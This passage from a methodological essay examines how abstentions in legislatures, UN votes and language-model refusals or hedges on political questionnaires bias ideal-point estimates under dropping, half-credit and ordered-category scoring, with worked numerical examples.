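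Rosas and Shomer chose two assemblies where earlier research gave reason to suspect that abstentions were not random. One was the lower house of Argentina's congress in 1993–1995, for which Luque and Sosa (2022), in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, list 64 roll calls and 256 legislators. Each missing vote matters more in such a short record, since a member who skips a quarter of the roll calls leaves only 48 votes to analyse. Rosas and Shomer report that modelling votes and abstentions together gave a more nuanced picture of these assemblies, but they concede that analysts cannot easily verify an assumption about why members abstain.

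*No News Is News* (Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl, 2015) builds the competing-principals account of abstention into the scaling model. American senators who run for president look less extreme in this model than when the analyst ignores their absences. This would fit a candidate who returns to Washington for the votes her party cares about and misses some on which she would have broken with it. But the correction depends on the assumed reason for the absences. If campaign travel alone decided which votes she missed, a model built on competing principals would correct for pressure that did not exist.

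Some chambers let members take no side by voting "present". In May 2021 the US House passed a bill to fund security at the Capitol by 213 votes to 212, with no Republican support. Six left-wing Democrats, known as the Squad, objected to more money for the police. Three of them voted no and three voted "present" (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*). If all six had voted no, the bill would have failed by 213 to 215. Voting "present" let three of them register an objection without defeating their party's bill, which is close to what the competing-principals account predicts.

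The default treatment codes the group's three noes as votes on the Republican side and drops its three "present" votes. The right code for "present" also depends on the chamber's rules. In the Illinois Senate, a bill needs yeas from a majority of all elected members, so a "present" vote counts against it as much as a nay does. In the US House, a "present" vote lowers the number of yeas a bill needs to pass.

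### Protest votes and "ends against the middle"

A legislator who finds a bill too weak can also vote against it, even though she prefers it to the status quo. Her motive resembles alienation, but her response is recorded as a nay instead of missing, and that nay misrepresents which of the two she prefers. Such protest votes show how far a few misread responses can move an estimate.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the left of her party, is the best-known example. Jeffrey Lewis analysed her record on Voteview, a website of congressional roll calls. Her NOMINATE score ranked only 41st most liberal among the 56 new Democrats in the House of 2019–2020. She had voted against nearly all other Democrats a few times. On one spending bill, she was the only Democrat to vote nay, and only ten Republicans voted yea. The estimated probability of her nay vote was less than 2%, even given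 her moderate NOMINATE score.

The same thing happens in the logistic scaling model. On party-line bills with a discrimination of 4 and a difficulty of 0, a member at −2 should vote left 99.97% of the time. If she casts four protest votes in 100, her most likely position is −0.79. The 96 loyal votes do little to keep the estimate near −2, because members at −2 and −0.79 both nearly always vote left on such bills. Lewis found the same imbalance in Ocasio-Cortez's record, since few roll calls had divided the Democratic left from the party's moderates. He also explains that protesting alone affects the estimate more than protesting in a group, because NOMINATE gives little weight to a bill as a measure of ideology when many liberals join the Republicans against it.

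Seo and colleagues try to identify these votes and remove their influence. They add a shift term to every vote and penalise every nonzero shift, so the estimator uses one only where the legislator's position explains the vote very badly. A shifted vote no longer affects her estimated position. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), their estimator moved Ocasio-Cortez from 0.475 to 0.032 in the 2019–2020 House.

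They describe her original rank of 0.475 as near the Democratic median, but the scale appears to cover the whole House, because the Republicans in the same table rank at about 0.7 and above. Democrats held only a little over half of the seats, so 0.475 is close to the right edge of the party. NOMINATE placed her to the right of 69% of Democrats, so both standard methods put her to the right of her party's median.

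The evidence for the correction is good but depends partly on the correction's own assumptions. In simulations with 1,455 bills, Seo and colleagues had four left-wing members each cast 80 protest votes. The standard estimates for these members were off by more than 0.6 units, and the new estimator's by no more than 0.2. But the simulated protests were sincere votes with the sign flipped, which is the kind of error the estimator is designed to detect. In real data, the estimator flagged nine of the 13 roll calls on which Lewis had identified likely protests by the Squad. On the other four, the Squad's votes did not stand out because enough other members had also voted unexpectedly.

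Fowler and Lewis instead give each member of the majority party her own probability of casting a protest vote, and allow protests only on motions that at least 90% of her party supports. In the 2021–2022 House, this adjustment moves the Squad's six members from ranks between 56th and 187th most liberal to six of the top seven. Yet protest votes make up fewer than one in 500 roll-call votes since the late 1880s. For the majority party, the adjusted positions also agree better with a measure based on campaign donations in 20 of the 21 Congresses that have both. The model still treats abstentions as uninformative, so the "present" votes of 2021 don't affect the estimates here either.

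Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, address the wider problem of people with opposing views who give the same response for different reasons. Two survey respondents may both disagree with a statement, one because it goes too far and the other because it does not go far enough. Their scaling model lets the chance of a given response rise and then fall along the scale. A legislator's chance of voting yea on a given bill still depends only on her position in this model. Fowler and Lewis object that equally extreme members can behave differently. Their example is Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee, who both have very liberal records, though only Ocasio-Cortez has cast many protest votes. Two language models with the same politics may likewise differ greatly in how readily they answer, so an analyst cannot treat a high refusal rate as a sign of extremity or of moderation.

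### Which reasons have a counterpart in language models

Of the reasons legislators abstain, pressure from competing principals has the clearest counterpart in language models. A user may ask a model to choose between two policies when its developer has trained it not to give political opinions. By presenting both sides, the model gives the user some information and still follows the developer's rule, much as voting "present" let the Squad avoid openly breaking with either side.

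But a legislator's party and constituents disagree about which way she should vote, while the user and the developer disagree about whether the model should take a side at all. If a rule against opinions applied equally to both sides, it would remove left and right answers in the same proportion, and the analyst could ignore the missing answers without shifting the estimate. The model's situation is more like the legislator's when the two pressures push in opposite political directions. The Llama models' extra refusals under conservative personas may be an example, if the cause is training that discourages some of the right-wing answers the prompt asks for, rather than the lack of ability that Kabir suspects.

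Indifference carries over if the analyst defines it by behaviour. Under this definition, a language model is indifferent on an item when its forced choices split about evenly over repeated trials, with no further assumption about its preferences. Researchers would need to test whether such a model also hedges more when it is free to do so, because training could make hedging depend only on the topic, regardless of how evenly the forced choices split.

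Language models may also decline to answer for a reason loosely like alienation, when both options of an item fit badly. If a questionnaire offers only "abolish all immigration controls" and "end all immigration", a model that picks moderate policies elsewhere may reject both, and so may one whose answers don't fit the usual left–right line. The analyst can test for this by adding an option close to the model's usual answers, which should make non-answers rarer if alienation is the reason. The new option has to be a real policy, because a neutral category would also attract models that follow a rule against taking sides.

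A refusal triggered by a topic fits none of the three accounts of abstention. If a filter blocks every question that names a candidate, the refusal does not depend on how good the outcomes are or on which vote each principal wants. The nearest parliamentary case is a member who must recuse herself from a whole class of bills. The missing answers are ignorable, but the estimate then describes only the language model's position on the remaining topics, which may differ from its position on the blocked ones.

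Legislators miss some votes because of illness or travel, and these absences may have little to do with ideology. The closest equivalents for a language model are technical failures, such as a timeout or a reply that hits the length limit, and the analyst can usually recognise these and repeat the request. Once technical failures are removed, the non-answers all come from the same process that produces the model's answers. The analyst therefore has more reason to suspect that they are related to ideology, and less reason to adopt the roll-call default of treating missing votes as ignorable.

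Lack of information carries over to language models. Legislators may skip a vote because they have not worked out a position, and a language model may decline an item about a recent bill or a local dispute that its training data barely cover. The analyst can test for this by supplying the missing facts in the prompt. If the model still declines to take a side, lack of information was probably not the reason.

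The remedies for protest votes transfer less easily. Fowler and Lewis identify a possible protest when a member breaks with a nearly united party, but language models have no parties. Seo and colleagues prove that the data can separate positions from shifts only if such votes affect fewer than half of the legislators and fewer than half of the bills. In a table of 12 language models, that allows at most five affected rows. Questionnaires can easily exceed this limit if badly worded statements lead most models to answer "disagree" for reasons unrelated to left and right. But the analyst can ask a language model why it disagreed, or split the statement into "goes too far" and "does not go far enough". Splitting the statement is safer, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

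### Telling indifference from a neutrality rule

Indifference and a neutrality rule often predict the same hedges. In the replication of the *Washington Post* test, both chatbots hedged far more on questions that divide the public than on fringe ones. Indifference would explain this if the chatbots' positions were near the centre of public opinion, because the difficulty of contested questions also lies there. A rule to present both sides wherever the public disagrees would explain it equally well.

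Forced choices can separate the two accounts because indifference implies a specific relation between forced answers and free ones. Use the earlier item once more, with a discrimination of 4, a difficulty of 0 and a cut-off of 2:

| Position | Right answers when forced to choose | Non-answers under indifference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
| +0.5 | 88% | 48% |
| +1 | 98% | 12% |

If indifference explains non-answers, they should become rarer as the forced choices become more lopsided, although the exact percentages depend on the cut-off. Indifference is a poor explanation if a language model picks the right-wing option in 98% of forced trials but still hedges in 90% of free ones, and hedges no more on items where its forced choices split evenly. Under a general neutrality rule, the model would hedge at about the same rate on all political items.

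A series of items on one topic gives a sharper comparison. The analyst could ask the model whether the minimum wage should be at least $5, $10, $15 and so on up to $50 an hour. If the model hedges because it is indifferent, its hedges should cluster around the amount where its answers switch from yes to no when it is forced to choose. If it hedges because the topic triggers a rule, it should hedge at every amount. If it hedges because of a rule tied to public controversy, it should hedge at the amounts where people are divided. The experiment can distinguish this last rule from indifference only if the model's switching point differs from the public's.

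The evidence so far shows that rules affect hedging, but not how much of it they explain. When Westwood and colleagues told language models to be neutral, the models expressed more ambivalence about the same topics, which indifference alone does not predict. This does not explain why models hedge without the instruction. Most of GPT-5.5's both-sides answers leaned at least slightly left, which points away from pure indifference, but a lean in free text is only suggestive evidence about forced choices.

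An even split under a forced choice may not mean that the model is indifferent. A model trained to be neutral might pick each side about half the time because of that training. A model that always picks the first option would also appear evenly split if the analyst reversed the order in half the trials and pooled the results, so the analyst should report results for each order separately. A lopsided split that persists when the order and wording change is stronger evidence against indifference than an even split is for it.

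## Leaving non-answers out

Most analysts leave non-answers out and fit the scaling model to the remaining answers. Few run experiments to find out why a language model took no side. The harm from leaving non-answers out depends more on which answers are missing than on how many.

### What happens to the likelihood

A dropped non-answer adds no factor to the likelihood, so the calculation runs as if nobody had put that item to the language model. If all items share the same discrimination and difficulty, the estimate depends only on the number of right and left answers that remain:

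position = b + ln(right answers / left answers) / a

Take 24 items with a = 1 and b = 0, and a language model that would give 6 right and 18 left answers if it always took a side. Its estimated position is ln(6/18) = −1.10. Now suppose it leaves 12 items unanswered and the analyst drops them:

| Right answers kept | Left answers kept | Estimated position | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
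| 6 | 18 | −1.10 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.10 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.61 | 0.77 |

In the last three rows the language model skips half of the items, yet the estimates range from the centre to well left of the true value. The analyst sees only one of these rows and cannot tell from the answers which. The standard error doesn't help either, because it is smaller for the wrong estimate of 0.00 than for the correct estimate of −1.10, which is based on the same number of answers.

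### How studies of language models do it

Some studies drop whole language models. The study of the Swiss questionnaire excluded four for refusing too often, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) leaves some out of one figure. The paper places 43 language models on scales with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters, telling each model to act as a member of the relevant group. On court cases, a model could answer "Neither". The court positions come from a table of 16 justices, 40 language models and 1,749 cases, and the figure omits the eight language models that chose "Neither" on more than half of the cases. The scaling model behind the figure allows only two answers, so the remaining models' "Neither" answers presumably count as missing.

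The role instruction keeps many non-answers from arising in the first place. In a robustness check, Aldahoul and colleagues put 92 survey items to the models again, asking for an answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter. They then measured agreement between the two sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, once with non-answers dropped and once with non-answers as a third category. Four of the models show how much this choice can matter:

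| Language model | Items kept after dropping | Kappa, non-answers dropped | Kappa, non-answers as a third category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 67% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61% | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 76% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Dropping non-answers makes Phi 3.5 Mini look perfectly consistent, but it removes a third of the model's items. It leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro with no items. Dropping whole models also raises average agreement. When non-answers count as a third category, average agreement is 0.53 across all models and 0.62 among the 33 that took a side on at least half of the items under every wording.

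Studies of free text can also lose answers at the labelling stage. For *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 language models to 89 political statements and trained a classifier to label each one as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Their bias score omits the unrelated responses. They also discarded every response that the classifier labelled with a confidence below 0.9, which removed about 33% of the data. Hedged text is probably harder to label with confidence, so the discarded responses may include some both-sides answers, though the 33% is not a refusal rate. The classifier's F1 score of 0.93 in testing (where 1 is perfect) applies only to responses that pass the confidence threshold.

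An analyst can also retry a failed prompt before excluding it. *Framing the Narrative* resubmitted each failed biography prompt up to five more times and excluded it from the analysis of stances only if all six attempts failed. Its refusal rates count only first attempts, so they overstate how much is missing from the final data.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent non-answers. They gave 26 language models three political questionnaires, ten times each, with prompts that allowed only a fixed set of answer codes. Where a questionnaire had a neutral option, they instructed the models not to use it as a default. The study reports no count of refused items, so it is unclear how well this worked. It does report how many ratings each model gave in a second task, which was to rate the political slant of news articles. Most gave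 1,062. Phi-3.5 gave the fewest, 936, and also had by far the largest leftward error, which is the result that most needs checking.

### The answer-rate ratio

Whether dropping biases the estimate depends on a single ratio. Let P be the chance that a language model would take the right side of an item if it always took a side. Let p1 be the share of its would-be right answers that it actually gives, and p0 the share of its would-be left answers that it gives. Then

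Pr(right answer, given) = P × p1

Pr(left answer, given) = (1 − P) × p0

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of a right answer among the answers the analyst keeps: P/(1 − P) × p1/p0. The logarithm of P/(1 − P) is a × (position − b), by the definition of the scaling model, so

Pr(right, given an answer) = logistic(a × (position − b) + ln(p1/p0))

The ratio p1/p0 is the answer-rate ratio. An analyst who drops non-answers and fits the ordinary equation omits the logarithm of this ratio, so another term has to compensate.

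In the 24-item example, the language model that ends up at 0.00 gives all 6 of its right answers but only 6 of its 18 left ones. Its answer-rate ratio is 3, and ln(3) = 1.10 is exactly how far its estimate moved. The model that ends up at −1.61 gives a third of its right answers and five ninths of its left ones, for a ratio of 0.6 and a shift of −0.51. The formula also reproduces the shift for the nearly indifferent legislator, who cast 57% of her would-be right votes and 15% of her would-be left ones. Her ratio is 3.75, and dividing its logarithm, 1.32, by the discrimination of 4 gives the move from +0.5 to +0.83.

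A language model can therefore refuse often without biasing the estimate. If it gives only 5% of its left answers and 5% of its right answers, the ratio is 1. A model that gives all of its left answers and 90% of its right answers rarely refuses, but its ratio is 0.9 and its estimate is biased slightly to the left.

If the ratio differs between items, the shift in position is approximately a weighted average of ln(p1/p0)/a over the items. Each weight is the item's answer rate multiplied by a² × P × (1 − P), the information an answer to the item gives about position. The same imbalance in refusals therefore affects the estimate a great deal on contested questions but hardly at all on questions where nearly every answer would be on the same side.

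Answers lost at the labelling stage affect the estimate in the same way, because the ratios multiply. If a classifier's confidence threshold keeps 60% of right-leaning answers and 75% of left-leaning ones, it contributes a ratio of 0.8 and moves the logit by −0.22, even if the language model never refuses. Faulborn and colleagues had two people label 264 responses by hand. Comparing the shares of agreeing and disagreeing responses in that sample that pass the threshold would give a rough check.

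Repeating a question after a refusal does not always bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose a language model gives 40% of its would-be right-leaning answers and 80% of its would-be left-leaning ones, a ratio of 0.5. If it picks a side afresh at each attempt, repetition leaves fewer questions unanswered, but the first answer it gives is equally biased whether it comes on the first attempt or the sixth. If the side is fixed and only the refusal is random, six attempts yield 95% of the right-leaning answers and nearly all of the left-leaning ones, which raises the ratio to 0.95. A procedure like the one in *Framing the Narrative* produces few exclusions, which is compatible with either outcome.

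The paired prompts of Aldahoul and colleagues could give a rough estimate of the ratio. The analyst would take the items on which a model gave a right-leaning answer when prompted as a voter, count how many it still answers when prompted "as an LLM", and then do the same for left-leaning answers. This assumes the voter answer is the one the model suppresses as an LLM, which may be wrong because the role itself may change the side the model takes. The published figures give only the total share of items kept for each model, not split by side.

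Non-answers can also depend on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of conversations with strongly conservative users and in almost none with anyone else. An analyst who dropped the non-answers and pooled the remaining conversations would be estimating the position Claude expresses to strongly conservative users. This might matter little for Claude, which did not adapt its answers to those users in the study. But if a model with the same pattern of non-answers agreed with whoever was asking, the pooled estimate would move right. Since the experimenter assigns the users' identities, the analyst can avoid the problem by estimating a position for each kind of user.

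### Where the shift ends up

If the item parameters come from human respondents and stay fixed, only the estimated position can change to account for the missing term, and it moves by ln(p1/p0)/a. With a ratio of 0.5, the shift is −0.17 when a = 4, −0.35 when a = 2 and −1.39 when a = 0.5. The shift is larger for weakly discriminating items (small a) because a respondent's position has to change more to produce the same change in the odds of an answer. On a scale where people's positions follow a standard normal distribution, even a shift of −0.35 moves a language model from the median person to the 36th percentile.

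If the analyst estimates the item parameters from language models alone, and all of them have the same ratio, the difficulties absorb the shift:

a × (position − b) + ln(p1/p0) = a × (position − [b − ln(p1/p0)/a])

The estimated difficulty is the expression in square brackets. With a = 1 and a ratio of 0.5, an item whose true difficulty is 0 has an estimated difficulty of 0.69, as if its right-leaning answer were further to the right than it is. The language models' estimated positions are unaffected.

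If the ratio differs between language models, leaving non-answers out can change their ranking. Suppose most models answer both sides at the same rate, including one at −0.60, but another at −0.20 gives its right-leaning answers half as often as its left-leaning ones. With a = 1, the second model appears at −0.89, to the left of the first, although its true position is further right. If developers train for political restraint in different ways, there is little reason to expect their models to share a ratio.

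The court scale of Aldahoul and colleagues lies between these two designs because it puts justices and language models in the same table. Two justices, Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, anchor the scale, so a ratio shared by all the models would tend to move them as a block relative to the justices while preserving the models' order. The case difficulties would absorb part of this shift, because at most nine justices vote on a case that up to 40 models may answer, and 305 of the cases have no individual justices' votes. A shared ratio below 1 could exaggerate the study's finding that every language model falls to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts.

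There is good reason to doubt that it did so here. Aldahoul and colleagues observe that the text of a court case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. A language model that cannot recognise the right-wing side is unlikely to withhold right-wing answers in particular. This argument does not apply to survey items about abortion or gun control, where the sides are obvious.

### When only position drives the gaps

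Under purely position-dependent non-answering, p1 equals p0 for a given respondent and item, so the extra term is zero. If the item parameters are known, leaving out non-answers then only reduces precision. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information, and each answer adds a² × P × (1 − P) to that total. With a = 1, an answer adds 0.25 when the respondent's position equals the item's difficulty but only 0.045 when the two are three units apart. An extreme respondent therefore has less total information even before non-answers are left out.

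Luque and Sosa (2021), in *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior*, found this pattern in simulated votes. In their study of the Colombian Senate of 2010–2014, they dropped missing votes, although they judged that these were not missing completely at random. To check the effect, they simulated an assembly of 91 members and 417 votes with 10%, 40% and 60% of the votes missing. More gaps meant wider intervals, especially for members far from the centre, but the political groups remained recognisable. They conclude that their findings are robust to the rate of missing data. That may be so, but the rate does not produce the bias, since the three versions of the 24-item example with gaps all have the same rate.

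Gaps that depend only on position can still distort the item parameters when the analyst estimates them from the same table. Suppose respondents' positions follow a standard normal distribution, and everyone to the right of centre skips an item with a = 1 and b = 0. About 32% of the remaining answers are then right-leaning, compared with 50% if everyone had answered. An analyst who used only this item, and assumed that those who answered it represented the whole population, would estimate its difficulty at about 0.9 instead of 0. In practice the analyst can tell from these respondents' other answers that they stand on the left, and with many other items most of the error disappears. Much of it can remain if the questionnaire is short or respondents skip most of it.

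### Compression from the prior

Bayesian estimates have a further problem, which appears even when the answer-rate ratio is exactly 1. The prior pulls every position towards its own mean, and it pulls harder when there are fewer answers to resist it. Luque and Sosa follow common practice in giving positions a standard normal prior. For items with a = 1 and b = 0, the most probable position under this prior is the one that satisfies

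right answers − (number of answers × Pr(right)) = position

Without the prior, the right-hand side would be zero and the expected number of right answers would match the observed number. With it, some mismatch remains, and a few answers can produce only a small one. For a language model that always splits one to three:

| Right answers kept | Left answers kept | Without the prior | With the prior |
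| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 18 | −1.10 | −0.91 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.10 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.10 | −0.51 |

Three language models with identical politics would therefore appear at three different positions, and the one that answers least would look the most moderate, meaning closest to the mean of the prior. Depending on the calibration, that mean may be the position of the average person or of the average language model.

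A prior that pulls estimates towards the centre can hide the shift caused by leaving non-answers out. The language model that kept 2 right and 10 left answers had an estimate of −1.61 without the prior. With the prior, its estimate is −1.07, close to the −1.10 that all 24 answers would have given without a prior. The two errors nearly cancel here by coincidence. If the language model had withheld left answers instead, both errors would have moved its estimate towards the centre.

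The prior can also reverse a ranking. In the *Washington Post* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked furthest left when the analyst dropped both-sides answers and used no prior. With the standard normal prior, and a = 1 and b = 0 for every question, Gemini's estimate is −0.67 from two left answers, while GPT-5.5's is −1.99 from 24 left answers and one right answer. Gemini's 95% interval would run from about −2.3 to +1.0, which includes GPT-5.5's estimate.

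## Scoring non-answers as a midpoint or as one side

Dropping non-answers can discard half of a questionnaire, so analysts sometimes score them instead. Half credit counts each non-answer as half a left-wing answer and half a right-wing one. An ordered scaling model puts non-answers in a middle category between left and right. One-side scoring counts them all as left-wing or all as right-wing. Each method makes an assumption about the missing answers, and if that assumption is wrong, it can distort the estimates more than dropping the non-answers would.

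Take the three records with gaps from the 24-item example. In each, the language model would be at −1.10 if it always took a side, and it leaves 12 items unanswered:

| What the analyst does with the 12 non-answers | 3 right, 9 left | 6 right, 6 left | 2 right, 10 left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | −1.10 | 0.00 | −1.61 |
| Half credit | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| Ordered middle category | −0.72 | 0.00 | −1.03 |
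| Count all as right | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| Count all as left | −1.95 | −1.10 | −2.40 |

Dropping non-answers recovers the true position when the language model withholds left and right answers at the same rate (3 right, 9 left). Counting every non-answer as left recovers it when all the withheld answers were in fact left (6 right, 6 left). The ordered model comes close on the record with 2 right and 10 left. Giving non-answers half credit doesn't recover the true position in any of the three columns.

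### Why half credit compresses

With identical items, half credit changes the formula for the position to

position = b + ln((right answers + non-answers/2) / (left answers + non-answers/2)) / a

For the record with 3 right and 9 left answers, the analyst adds 6 to each side and gets ln(9/15) = −0.51.

Half credit moves the estimate even though the refusals in this record are unrelated to the suppressed answers. A language model at −1.10 gives the right-side answer to these items a quarter of the time, so the 12 missing answers would have split 3 to 9, like the rest. Half credit counts them as 6 to 6, which is correct only for a respondent whose position equals the item's difficulty. For any other respondent, it pulls the estimate toward that difficulty, and the pull grows with the number of refusals. The same model's estimate would be −0.79 if it refused a quarter of the items and −0.10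 if it refused 90% of them.

A Bayesian prior also pulls the estimates for reticent language models towards the middle, but this effect shrinks as the questionnaire gets longer, while the effect of half credit does not. With 2,400 items and the same proportions, a standard normal prior would hardly change the estimate, but half credit would still give −0.51.

Half credit pulls an estimate towards the difficulty of the unanswered items, which need not be the centre of the scale. Suppose all items have a = 1, and a language model gives 3 right-wing and 9 left-wing answers to contested items with b = 0 but declines 12 fringe items with b = +2. Dropping the non-answers gives an estimate of −1.10. Half credit gives +0.36, to the right of centre. A respondent at −1.10 would take the right-wing side of those fringe items only 4% of the time, so half credit on all 12, equivalent to six right-wing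 answers, looks like strong evidence of right-wing views.

Half credit also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The standard error for the record with 3 right and 9 left answers is 0.67 when the analyst drops the non-answers. With half credit it falls to 0.42, below the 0.47 for a complete record. A language model that refused all 24 items would get an estimate of exactly 0.00 with a standard error of 0.41, the smallest value that 24 such items can produce.

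### Half credit in published scores

Studies that compute a score instead of fitting a scaling model often use half credit without calling it that. The bias score of Faulborn and colleagues takes the share of responses that agree with a set of statements and subtracts the share that disagree. Neutral responses stay in the denominator:

(agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

Scoring a neutral response as 0 on a scale from −1 to +1 gives it half credit, because it counts as half an agreement and half a disagreement. If half of a model's responses are neutral, its score is half what it would be without them.

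Faulborn and colleagues score neutral responses as zero because they hold that a model which argues for both political sides has no reliable place on an ideological scale, and so should not count as biased. They also had GPT-4 write a political opposite of each statement, so that a model that agrees with everything would score zero. A zero for neutral responses makes sense as a measure of bias in the text that users read, but it makes less sense as an estimate of the model's position. A model scores zero if it is neutral on every statement, if it agrees with every statement and its opposite, or if it takes the left side half the time, but only the last pattern is evidence that the model is near the centre.

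Voting-advice tests use similar arithmetic. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a 38-statement questionnaire from Germany's federal agency for civic education that compares a voter's views with those of the parties. The models could answer "Yes", "Neutral" or "No", which the researchers coded as 0, 1 and 2. A model's agreement with a party on a statement is 1 minus half the distance between their codes, so "Neutral" counts as half agreement with any party that answered "Yes" or "No".

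Exler and colleagues converted agreement into a political position by giving each model an imaginary parliament. Five parties receive seats in proportion to the model's agreement with them, and the score is the average position of those seats, from −1 for the Left party to +1 for the far-right AfD. If every party had taken a side on every statement, a model that always answered "Neutral" would agree equally with all five and score exactly 0. The scale also places the Greens at 0, although the paper classes them as centre-left.

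Most of the models chose "Neutral" more often in German than in English. Simplescaling S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. The models' leftward scores averaged 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. Exler and colleagues argue that neutral answers tend to match different parties rather than mark a centrist position. They think the language of the question probably changes the models' political preferences, because the score changes along with the neutral answers.

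However, half credit would move the average in the same direction even if no preferences changed, because extra neutral answers make a model's agreement with the parties more equal. Some preferences did change, since Simplescaling S1 also answered no in English to a few statements it had answered yes to in German. An analyst could separate the two effects by recomputing the scores using only the statements on which a model took a side in both languages. The paper's main finding, that larger models are further left, needs the same check, because half credit exaggerates the trend if smaller models choose "Neutral" more often.

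Midpoint scoring can also widen a difference between groups. Suppose a language model always gives left-wing users a left answer, but gives right-wing users a left answer in 40% of conversations and refuses in the rest. If left answers are coded as −1 and refusals are dropped, both groups average −1, so the model's answers don't seem to depend on who is asking. If refusals are coded as 0, the averages are −1 and −0.4. A similar pattern could explain why the slope for Gemma's climate answers more than tripled when refusals were scored as midpoints. The larger slope correctly reflects a difference in how the model treats the two groups, but it doesn't show that the model expresses different views to them.

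### A middle category in an ordered scaling model

An ordered scaling model doesn't assign the non-answer to either side. It gives each item two thresholds, a lower one, b_L, and an upper one, b_R:

Pr(left answer) = logistic(a × (b_L − position))

Pr(right answer) = logistic(a × (position − b_R))

Pr(non-answer) = 1 − Pr(left answer) − Pr(right answer)

Each answer can be thought of as the respondent's position plus random noise. If the sum is below the lower threshold, the respondent answers left, and if it is above the upper threshold, the respondent answers right. Anything in between produces a non-answer. The crucial assumption is that non-answers are most likely when the respondent's position is halfway between the thresholds, and less likely the further it is from that point in either direction. With a = 1 and thresholds at −1 and +1, a respondent at 0 gives no answer 46% of the time,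 and a respondent at −3 or +3 only 10% of the time.

Abstention from indifference follows exactly this pattern. The nearly indifferent legislator from the earlier example has a discrimination of 4 and a cut-off of 2, so her thresholds are −0.5 and +0.5. Dropping her abstentions moved her from +0.5 to +0.83. An ordered scaling model with those thresholds puts her back at +0.5.

The same reasoning explains why the ordered model does well on the record with 2 right and 10 left answers. A respondent at −1.10 with thresholds at ±1.37 would on average give 1.9 right and 10.4 left answers to 24 items, which is close to that record. It would withhold a larger share of its right answers than of its left ones, because its right answers are mostly close calls. The record with 3 right and 9 left answers doesn't fit this pattern, but the ordered model still treats the 12 non-answers as evidence of moderation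 and moves the estimate to −0.72.

The table uses thresholds at equal distances from zero, with the distance chosen to fit each record as well as possible. The ordered estimate is then the average of the two one-side estimates. In practice an analyst would estimate the thresholds from many respondents, and the ordered estimate can depend heavily on where the thresholds are. For the record with 3 right and 9 left answers, the estimate is −0.44 with thresholds at ±0.5, −0.61 at ±1, and −1.22 at ±2.

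The ordered model can also make a language model look more extreme because it answers more often. With the thresholds still at ±1, two language models that would both split 6 to 18 if they always took a side can get different estimates. One that answers every item gets −1.78, while one that skips half of the items regardless of side gets −0.61. If developers differ in how strictly they train for political restraint, that difference will appear in the estimates as a political one.

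Wachter and colleagues argue that ideological tests made for people overlook developers' aim of training language models to avoid ideological stances. A neutral answer may therefore give little information about the position a model would take if it had to choose.

Analysts can check, item by item, whether non-answers belong between left and right answers. They estimate each language model's position from the other items, then compare the average positions of the models that answered left, gave no answer or answered right. If the non-answering group's average isn't between the other two, non-answers don't belong in the middle for that item. With 12 language models the groups would be tiny, so the check needs many models, or many versions of each.

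### Abstention at the United Nations

The best-known use of an ordered middle category comes from the UN General Assembly, where states can vote yes, vote no or abstain. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) used votes from 1946 to 2012 to place states on a single scale of support for the US-led liberal order. Their model treats yes, abstain and no as three ordered levels. A simpler index on the website *United Nations General Assembly Voting, 1946-2020* measures how similarly two states vote, and counts an abstention as half a disagreement with either a yes or a no, as the Wahl-O-Mat score does with "Neutral".

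This ordering is reasonable at the UN, where an abstention is a public choice that governments use to say something milder than no. Crisis Group reports that some members have used the Assembly to signal displeasure with Moscow without voting against it. China abstained on key resolutions about Ukraine, and Western officials took this as a coded rebuke to President Putin. An abstention on such a resolution displeases Russia more than a no but less than a yes, so it belongs between the two.

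Even there, some abstentions have other causes. *Signalling opposition or struggling to compromise?* finds that coalition governments abstain more as their parties drift apart ideologically, especially since the end of the Cold War. The paper concludes that this calls into question the usual measures of states' preferences, many of which treat an abstention as a weaker form of disapproval than a no vote.

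How much scoring abstentions as a midpoint distorts the estimates depends on the coalition. Suppose a resolution has a difficulty of 0 and the parties in one government stand at −1.5 and +0.5. They can't agree, so the government abstains. Another government has parties at −0.6 and −0.4, and votes left. Both governments average −0.5, but the ordered model will put the divided one nearer the middle. An analyst can infer from the abstention that the coalition straddles the difficulty, but can't reliably infer its average position.

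Another objection is that the ordering may hold for only some resolutions. In *A Unified Framework for Ideal Point Estimation*, Goplerud points out that the model of Bailey and colleagues assumes the ordering for every item, and proposes a more general scaling model that can relax this assumption.

The UN coding makes sense for a language model only if a non-answer is a weaker form of taking a side. That is plausible when a model softens its disagreement, as it might by listing arguments for and against a flat tax where a blunter model would say it opposes one. It is much less plausible when a keyword triggers a refusal. The earlier series of minimum-wage questions could test this, because if the coding fits, hedges should cluster where the model's forced choices switch sides. Refusals, midpoint answers and both-sides answers may need separate checks, because the coding could fit one type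 but not the others.

### What people mean by a middle answer

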